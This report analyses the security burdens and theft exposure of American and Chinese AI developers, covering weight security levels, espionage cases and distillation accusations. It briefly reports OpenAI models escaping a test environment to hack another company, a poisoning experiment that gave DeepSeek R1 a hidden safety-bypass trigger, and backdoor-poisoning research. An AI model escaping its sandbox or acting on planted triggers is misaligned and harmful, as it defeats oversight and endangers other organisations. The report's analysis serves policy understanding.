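# Do American and Chinese AI developers bear unequal costs in protecting their model weights?

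## What is being protected, and what would count as an unequal burden?

AI weight security means preventing people from copying a trained AI model without its developer's permission. A modern model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, work mostly in the United States and China. Developers in both countries must guard against theft, including by foreign intelligence services.

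Protecting model weights costs money, slows research and restricts researchers. It is hard to determine whether American developers bear a greater burden than Chinese ones, because "greater burden" can mean several things and the two groups treat their weights differently. Some leading Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

### The file, and what a thief gets

The weights of *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fit on a portable drive. There are 2.8 trillion of them, and iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight. Running the model, however, requires server hardware far more powerful than a laptop.

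A thief needs little more than the weights file to use a stolen model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, listed two other requirements. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The other is the architecture, meaning the layout of the model before training begins, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. By comparison, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, but whoever steals a model's weights still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run it.

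A thief also gains control over how the model is used. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor customers and cut them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual safeguards as a mixture of special training, content filters and enforcement of usage policies. The filters and policy enforcement operate outside the weights file, so someone who has the file can bypass both. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that such a person faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push a legitimate company towards caution.

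A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Outsiders may still use it through a chat window or by sending requests from their own software, and some developers let customers adjust it for their own purposes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies after that point.

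### What a thief could take instead

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for training models, such as a better way to clean training data or a design that uses each chip more efficiently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, calls them "algorithmic insights" and contrasts them with weights. A thief can run stolen weights immediately but has to apply a stolen method in training. The method can then improve every model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

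Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the core of that technique before its publication could have made each of their own later language models much more usable, even though they would not have obtained a finished model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. That figure covers all algorithmic progress, much of which researchers published openly, so it overstates what a thief would gain from any one company's secrets. Still, it suggests why a rival short of chips would want such secrets.

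Distillation means training one model (the "student") to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it to someone else's model by asking it a great many questions and training on the answers. RAND counted distillation among the ways of attacking a closed model, but it doesn't involve taking the weights, so even perfect security around the weight file would not prevent it. Developers defend against it by spotting suspicious queries and limiting how much any one account can ask. Complaints about distillation campaigns, however serious, are therefore not complaints about stolen weights.

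### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Typical measures |
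| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; an insider-threat programme |
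| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

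Insiders do not match the SL3 row well, because a disgruntled researcher has nothing like $1 million or a team of ten but does have a staff pass and a login. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The steps between levels are also uneven. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one that someone could "plausibly" claim does so. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. An SL5 Standard followed in 2026.

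RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier companies. They largely agreed on security levels SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

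The most controversial measures at these levels were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Any estimate of the cost of stopping a first-rate intelligence service therefore depends on a disputed list of measures.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. But RAND also warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. RAND does not name any country, but its warning also complicates any international comparison that counts government help purely as a saving, because an agency that can protect a developer may also be able to seize the developer's property.

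### Why secrets are harder to contain

The size of model weights helps developers protect them, because moving terabytes out of a data centre takes time and leaves traces. It also helps that most employees can do their jobs without reading the raw file. Methods lack these protections. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the most valuable ones can be short. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in casual conversation.

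Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to cover this problem, using a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They kept the scale's five classes of attacker and identified 44 routes of attack. Six are new and specific to secrets, including former employees, people coaxed into talking, and somebody looking over a researcher's shoulder.

The first two insight security levels (ISL1 and ISL2) mostly involve basic security practices and informally limiting information to the teams that need it. At ISL3, a developer divides its research into formal compartments with their own access lists, and staff start to notice the inconvenience. ISL4 adds strict international travel policies, requires staff to report certain relationships, and limits remote work to approved fixed locations. ISL5 prohibits remote work on the protected methods, and its measures include on-site living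 quarters. Developers may be unable to implement some of the higher-level measures without government involvement.

These requirements are in addition to an appropriate level of protection for the weights, but the two levels needn't match. A developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

The experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular organisation. Much of the pressure on employees' lives seems to come from protecting methods rather than weights. A developer could secure its weights fairly tightly and still let its researchers travel, but it would struggle to protect what they know without restricting their travel.

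### Burden and exposure

Two quantities are easy to run together in this debate. The security burden is what protection costs a developer after any government contribution:

**Burden = money spent + research output lost + cost of limits on staff − what the state pays**

Exposure is the loss that a developer can expect from theft:

**Exposure = chance of theft × harm if it happens**

The second formula is the ordinary idea of risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Nobody has good numbers for most of the terms in these formulas. A cancelled conference trip has no market price, and the chance that a state agency gets into a given company is unknown. The formulas are still useful because a low burden is ambiguous without them.

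A developer has a low burden if its government pays for the guards. It also has a low burden if it owns little worth stealing and sensibly buys little protection. And it has a low burden if it owns something valuable and simply neglects to guard it. Only neglect leaves the developer exposed. (This assumes that the protection the government pays for actually works.)

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each spend $100 million a year on security and lose another $40 million through slower research and restrictions on staff. Alder gets nothing from its government and keeps a closed model whose theft would cost it $5 billion. Birch gets $60 million back from its government and would lose only $500 million if its model were stolen. Because they buy the same protection, each has an assumed 4% annual chance of theft. The last row of the table shows Birch after it has given up on security,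 with the chance of theft at 40%.

| $ million a year, except chance and harm | Spending | Lost research and staff limits | State pays | **Burden** | Chance of theft | Harm ($ million) | **Exposure** |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 100 | 40 | 0 | **140** | 4% | 5,000 | **200** |
| Birch | 100 | 40 | 60 | **80** | 4% | 500 | **20** |
| Birch, neglecting security | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10** | 40% | 500 | **200** |

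Alder and a diligent Birch have the same security budget, but Alder's burden is $60 million higher, entirely because of the government's contribution. Alder's exposure is also ten times as large, entirely because of what it owns. If Birch stops trying to protect its weights, its burden falls by $70 million a year, to almost nothing, but its expected losses rise by $180 million, to Alder's level. Comparing only the burdens would make this look like an advantage for Birch.

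Governments can also help developers without giving them money. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments hold classified intelligence about threats that developers lack. If Alder's government passed on warnings that halved the chance of theft, Alder's exposure would fall to $100 million while its burden stayed at $140 million. A $100 million subsidy would instead cut its burden to $40 million and leave its exposure at $200 million.

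These calculations count only harm to the developer. A stolen model could also hurt people with no stake in the company, for instance through cyberattacks, so a developer that considers only its own losses will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want. This gives governments a reason to demand more security than a company would choose, and such demands can increase the company's burden even if its own exposure stays the same.

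Comparing American and Chinese developers therefore requires evidence on five matters. The first is the threat, meaning who steals from each side and how strong their motives are. The second is how much money each developer spends on protection and how much research it loses, together with the level of security it gets in return. The third is state help, which has to be subtracted from that burden, with some allowance for help that comes as intelligence or policing. The fourth is restrictions on staff, which need separate treatment because they fall on individuals and company accounts don't record them properly. The fifth is publication, because a developer that releases its weights has little reason to guard them afterwards but may still have methods and unreleased models that a rival would like to see.

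## What has each side lost to theft so far?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from a developer in either country. At least one theft of secrets from an American company has led to a conviction, and American companies say Chinese competitors have used distillation to copy their models' abilities on a huge scale. China makes a similar complaint about American companies in much vaguer terms. There seems to be no documented theft of any kind from a Chinese AI developer. The reported losses are therefore mostly American, though this is probably due in part to the two countries differing in what they can detect and choose to publish.

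### Weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed weight theft appears to have become public since.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI was still investigating. The incident shows that an AI company's defences can fail, but it is poor evidence about foreign spies because the attacker was another company's software.

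Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a congressional committee in April that people inside the industry believe foreign states regularly steal model weights. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports President Trump's agenda, and took the claim from a 2025 report by a firm called Gladstone AI. The same report repeated a joke among researchers at one frontier developer that their employer should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab because spies were probably watching everything it did. The researchers may well be right, but the beliefs of unnamed employees are mostly evidence of how weak security looks from the inside, and they don't identify any specific model that was stolen.

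There is better evidence of attempted theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) describes hackers with various motives targeting companies' private models and source code. Google's analysts counted model weights among the high-value targets, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Mahmood also cites OpenAI's 2024 disclosure that a Chinese espionage group had been sending OpenAI employees personalised, deceptive emails.

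CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm, concluded that China-linked hackers posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies in the year to March 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), it named no victims, and its category of technology companies ranged from chipmakers to IT consultancies, so the finding doesn't show whether a frontier developer lost anything. CrowdStrike also described North Korean operatives who use fake identities to get remote IT jobs, send most of their salaries to the government and gain access they can use for spying. Russian and Iranian groups heavily target the sector too. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the findings and said that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law.

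### Secrets

The clearest American loss involved documents. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mahmood told the committee that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of AI-related secrets in 2022 and 2023, including information on how Google operates its AI data centres. Ding referred to Google's platform of ten thousand processors in a group on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

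Accounts differ somewhat on whom Ding was working for. Mahmood told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers set off the thefts and that Ding meant them to benefit China's national AI programme. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes the 2024 indictment as a case of sharing secrets with two Chinese companies. Both accounts can be true. In American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret knowing or hoping that a foreign government will benefit, and the jury found Ding guilty of this on seven counts. The claim about intelligence officers deserves more caution because it comes secondhand from a witness who was arguing for a tougher response to China.

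It is also unclear how much any Chinese developer gained. Knowing how to run a large cluster of processors is most useful to someone who has one, and the public accounts don't trace Ding's documents to a working Chinese data centre. The case does show that one employee could take a great deal of valuable material from one of the richest companies in the world.

### Capabilities copied through ordinary access

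Most American complaints are about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges, roughly four fifths, to MiniMax.

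Sixteen million exchanges is a tiny amount of text compared with what a developer uses in the first stage of training a large model, but it is a lot for the later stages. According to its R1 paper, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of Anthropic's figure, to teach smaller models to reason. An exchange isn't the same as a finished training example, and many of the 16 million may have been tests or duplicates, but the volume is still large enough to matter.

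OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to Congress the same month. It reported suspicious behaviour from several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories, as well as distillation attempts from Russia. OpenAI said that attackers were still collecting answers to train on, but had also begun using its models to filter their data and to score a model's answers during training in place of human raters.

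The White House took up the complaint in a memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. In July, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026), a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* identifies the official as Kratsios and the model as Claude Fable 5. It dates the accusation to June, probably by mistake, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions the same week as the accusation.

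The American companies still have their weights, and whoever ran the accounts presumably paid for at least some of the answers. The companies lost an advantage over competitors, and American officials give different impressions of its size. In April Kratsios argued that distilled models only appear to match American ones and rest on "fragile foundations". Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady gap, averaging about seven months since 2023. Mahmood thinks distillation may explain this, because independent work would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. That argument is weak, since two groups that read much of the same published research and improve at about the same rate would also stay a constant distance apart. Mahmood concedes elsewhere in the testimony that the effect on Chinese progress is hard to estimate.

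### The advisory of 8 September

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the fullest official account, a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation, in 2026. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

| Company | When | American models it allegedly copied | Alleged use |
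| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | GPT-5 and several Claude models | Software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and the coding tool Claude Code | Improving M2 |
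| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine GPT and Claude models | Coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, purpose aside |

American developers restrict access from China, so the companies needed ways around the restrictions. The agencies describe several:

- Some requests go directly to the American developer's application programming interface (API), the connection through which outside software sends questions to a model.
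- Others go through cloud providers, or through aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure who is asking.
- A grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", forwards requests from users in China and passes back the answers.
- Teams of developers share premium subscriptions that their employer has bought in bulk, which saves money.

When an American developer blocks one route, the software switches to another. The Chinese companies also check the quality of the answers in case the American side has begun to tamper with them. The agencies advise American developers to do this by subtly altering their responses to suspected copiers. The agencies also accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code for its own programming and giving the tool hidden instructions saying it was a MiniMax product.

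The agencies go further than earlier accusers by claiming that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Supporting that claim would require knowing how the models would have performed without the American data, which a list of source models can't show. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company obtained by distillation, a fair but limited criticism.

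The list has some oddities. Moonshot's eighteen sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025, so Moonshot did not need a fake account to use it. The list also has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", a popular nickname for the same model.

### Do the dates work?

The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are a bigger problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve were public.

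| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Before R1's first release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
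| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, as OpenAI sold no models under exactly these names | Unclear |

Eight of the twelve models came out too late to have contributed to the original R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' own period, because it came out in late September 2025, after mid-2025.

The most charitable explanation is that the agencies use "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated both during 2025, releasing a new R1 in May and further versions of V3 up to December. A late version of V3 could have drawn on anything in the table. The MiniMax entry fits this reading, since it lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for M2, which MiniMax first released in October. But an official document that makes accusations this serious should distinguish between versions, and the period it gives for DeepSeek would be wrong even under this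 reading.

The advisory therefore offers much less support for the popular story that DeepSeek startled the world in January 2025 with a model copied from American ones, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the two models with unclear names could have been copied for that model. Other evidence suggests copying but doesn't settle the matter. A congressional committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very likely used OpenAI's models to create R1, and Mahmood notes that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weak proof of deliberate distillation, because a model can learn to do this from the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online.

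### What did the Chinese government know?

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This says little about the government's involvement, since any official who read the news after Anthropic's announcement in February was aware of the allegations. CyberScoop makes a stronger claim, that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

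In June 2026, China's security ministry warned Chinese developers that relay services for foreign AI models could breach users' privacy and trade their data illegally (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry therefore knew about the grey market. Its warning can be read as evidence that the government knew how Chinese developers were reaching American models, but it is harder to read as encouragement.

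This distinction matters for comparing burdens because a company that rents accounts to query a model is a very different opponent from an intelligence service with a thousand specialists. The record of distillation shows that American developers have a problem with commercial copying, but it isn't evidence that they have already lost weights to the kind of attacker that the highest security levels are meant to stop.

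### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government rejected the advisory within a day. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the foreign ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment, but Lyngaas's article contains no reply from either.

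Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the complaint has some merit. The DeepSeek entry is more detailed than earlier American accusations, naming models, a period and a set of skills, but it includes no account records or request logs that an outsider could check. Outsiders can check only the dates, and those contain errors. However, Anthropic and OpenAI made their accusations months earlier, apparently based on what they saw on their own systems, and it would be surprising if all the accusations were baseless.

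China's commerce ministry made its own accusation on 27 July, saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" while developing their own. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) seems to refer to this accusation when it reports that each side accuses the other of stealing AI capabilities. The ministry's quoted statement gives no names or numbers.

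The claim is plausible. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, so many American companies evidently use them, and some probably train on the outputs. But the two accusations describe different acts. The American one involves fake accounts and broken terms of service. Someone who distils an open-weight Chinese model can usually download it, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to train on its outputs. That is hard to call theft, even if China is right that the technique is the same.

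### Have Chinese developers lost anything?

There seems to be no public record of theft from a Chinese AI developer, but Chinese officials worry about the possibility. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models.

Chinese developers have suffered other kinds of attack. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model, and in January 2025 DeepSeek reported large-scale malicious attacks on its services. According to Mahmood, a lone Western researcher also tampered with a DeepSeek model as an experiment. The researcher planted manipulated text in public code repositories, correctly guessing that AI companies would collect it as training data. DeepSeek collected the text while building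 R1, and the finished model contained a hidden trigger that let the researcher bypass its safety restrictions. The experiment cost almost nothing and did not involve stealing anything from DeepSeek.

China has a longer list of complaints about American hacking of other technology targets. The best-supported complaint involves Huawei, the telecommunications company that now also makes AI chips. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. Der Spiegel added that the agency had obtained source code for some of the company's products. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security publicly made the same accusation and said the intrusion began in 2009. In October 2025 the ministry accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time,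 from 2022 onwards, but the ministry is the only source for that allegation.

Neither case involved an AI model, but the Huawei case suggests that American intelligence has been willing and able to take proprietary code from a leading Chinese technology company. An agency that could do that in 2009 could presumably try the same against Alibaba.

China's most recent warning is about what American AI might do. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

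### How much does silence prove?

Successful espionage tends to stay hidden or come to light late. Ding began taking documents in 2022, and prosecutors indicted him in 2024. The ministry disclosed the attacks on the time centre about three years after the date it gave for the first one. The Huawei operation took five years to reach the newspapers. Frontier weights have been worth a major spying operation for only a few years, and given these delays, a theft of weights in 2025 might easily not become public until 2028 or later.

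Some kinds of theft are also easier to notice than others. Distillation passes through the victim's own servers, so Anthropic could count the exchanges, but a spy who copies a file may leave a trace in a log that nobody reads. The published cases are largely the ones companies are able to see, so they do not establish that distillation is common and weight theft rare. China's record is incomplete for the same reason. Alibaba cannot count the questions that an American company puts to a downloaded copy of one of its open models, so it could not produce a figure like Anthropic's even if the copying were just as heavy.

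The two countries also differ in how they disclose theft. American cases reach the public through trials, congressional hearings, company announcements and security firms that have services to sell. Chinese accusations come mainly from ministries and state media, and Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors. But American openness has limits. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what AI security most needed. The respondents ranked better sharing of information about incidents second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. They would presumably have ranked it lower if companies already told each other about their breaches.

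A rough calculation shows how much this should affect one's beliefs. Let *p* be the chance, before checking the news, that someone has stolen weights from a country's developers, and let *d* be the chance that such a theft would be public by now. After hearing nothing, the chance of a theft becomes

**p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

Suppose we start with an invented 30% estimate that a developer's weights have been stolen. If a theft had a 60% chance of becoming public, the absence of any public report lowers the estimate to about 15%. If that chance were only 10%, the estimate would fall only to 28%.

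*d* is probably higher in the United States than in China, so the absence of reported thefts is somewhat more reassuring about American developers. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Ministry of State Security has shown that it will publicise American hacking when it wants to, and a theft from DeepSeek or Alibaba would make good propaganda. *d* is likely to be low in both countries for a careful operation by a first-rate intelligence service.

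## Which side has more reason to steal?

China probably has more to gain from stealing model weights, because the best models are American. A thief gains at most the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best one the thief already has. For a Chinese thief, that is several months of progress. An American thief who took the best Chinese model would get something weaker than what American developers already run, and would mainly learn how far China has come. This argument is mostly right, but the gap has narrowed, and capability isn't the only thing worth stealing.

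### How wide is the gap?

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that merges many tests into a single index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, the figure Mahmood cited in April 2026. That same month, Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity, told a congressional commission that the gap was about half a year (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

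The latest figures are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until another strong open-weight model comes out, so the result depends heavily on the date of measurement. Epoch AI instead averages the gap over the period since January 2026 and gets four months.

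Those lower figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. Chinese companies may have better closed models, which would make the true gap between the two countries even smaller.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain.

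China is further behind in hacking, the skill that most interests an intelligence service. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

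*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the overall performance gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. Such percentages can mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in Raschka's comparison, about 8% below the leading closed model's 368, a difference that took American developers three months to achieve.

### What would a stolen model add?

All these figures describe models that the public can use, and a spy would prefer the ones it can't. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the real risk is the theft of "internal models", which a developer is still testing or uses only for its own research. Their head start adds to a thief's gain, although the thief's own country may have unreleased models as well:

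**Gain in months = public gap + victim's private lead − thief's private lead**

Suppose America's public models are three months ahead of China's, American developers keep their best models private for four months, and Chinese developers keep theirs private for one. A Chinese thief then gains six months. An American thief gains no capability unless China's private models are more than seven months ahead of its public ones.

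Such a hidden lead is possible. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans have the best models just because they are American. But a secret Chinese model that far ahead would need many advanced chips, which China lacks.

The advantage from stealing a model is also temporary. If Chinese developers are six months behind, they will have an equally good model of their own about six months after the theft. To keep up by stealing, they would have to steal repeatedly from a victim that might have noticed the first theft. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, suggests that thieves might get only one chance, but adds that they could well get many because security is hard.

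A model that speeds up AI research would be an exception. Banerjee imagines one that makes its developer's research five times faster. In six months, that developer would make 30 months of progress at the old rate. Its rival would make six, so the gap would grow by 24 months. A rival that stole the model early could avoid falling so far behind. Banerjee thinks it would become dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. That seems too strong, because the leader would still have the same model and probably more chips to run it on. But an estimate of "three months" or "six months" badly understates what such a model would be worth to China.

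A developer that is behind overall can still be ahead in a particular technique, so the argument applies less neatly to methods than to weights. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If that is true, an American developer would save a lot of money by learning how the design works. Developers who are short of chips have a strong reason to look for such savings, so Chinese companies may have more secrets worth stealing than their models' scores suggest.

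### A race for reach

Lohn warned the commission against assuming that China wants what the United States wants. In Lohn's account, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, hoping it will replace much of the workforce and improve itself, while China wants its AI to be widely used. Chinese developers give away models that are good enough for many jobs, which undercuts American services and weakens the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. A few months' lead in capability matters less when the goal is wide use.

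Some of Lohn's evidence concerns American technology that China has turned down. American companies don't offer their services in China, and China's internet filters block those services anyway. In late 2025 the United States loosened its export controls on some AI chips, and the following April the Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any. Beijing apparently would rather have too few chips than depend on foreign ones.

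China has reasons to distrust American models too. Researchers have found that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. A Chinese ministry that stole Claude would have to consider whether it contained hidden triggers or other sabotage.

Lohn fairly called China's incentives mixed, because the same testimony describes billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips and a long effort to recruit AI researchers. The two races also overlap. A company that publishes a model 64 days behind the frontier evidently cares about capability, and so does the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. In a September 2026 article on AI, he called for a "systemic leap" in China's abilities, as translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

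Stolen weights are also awkward to use for a developer competing for reach, because publishing the model would publish evidence of the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious release. An intelligence service that used the model quietly would run much less risk of being caught.

Lohn thought China's motive to steal was growing anyway, partly because of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had withheld from general release. Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. This is a little overstated, since the UK government's AI Security Institute had published test results for an early version, though these are a poor substitute for having the model. The companies that use AI to find software flaws had also built up a backlog of thousands of new ones.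 A spy who stole the list could exploit those flaws straight away, without running any model.

### Does a shortage of chips weaken the motive?

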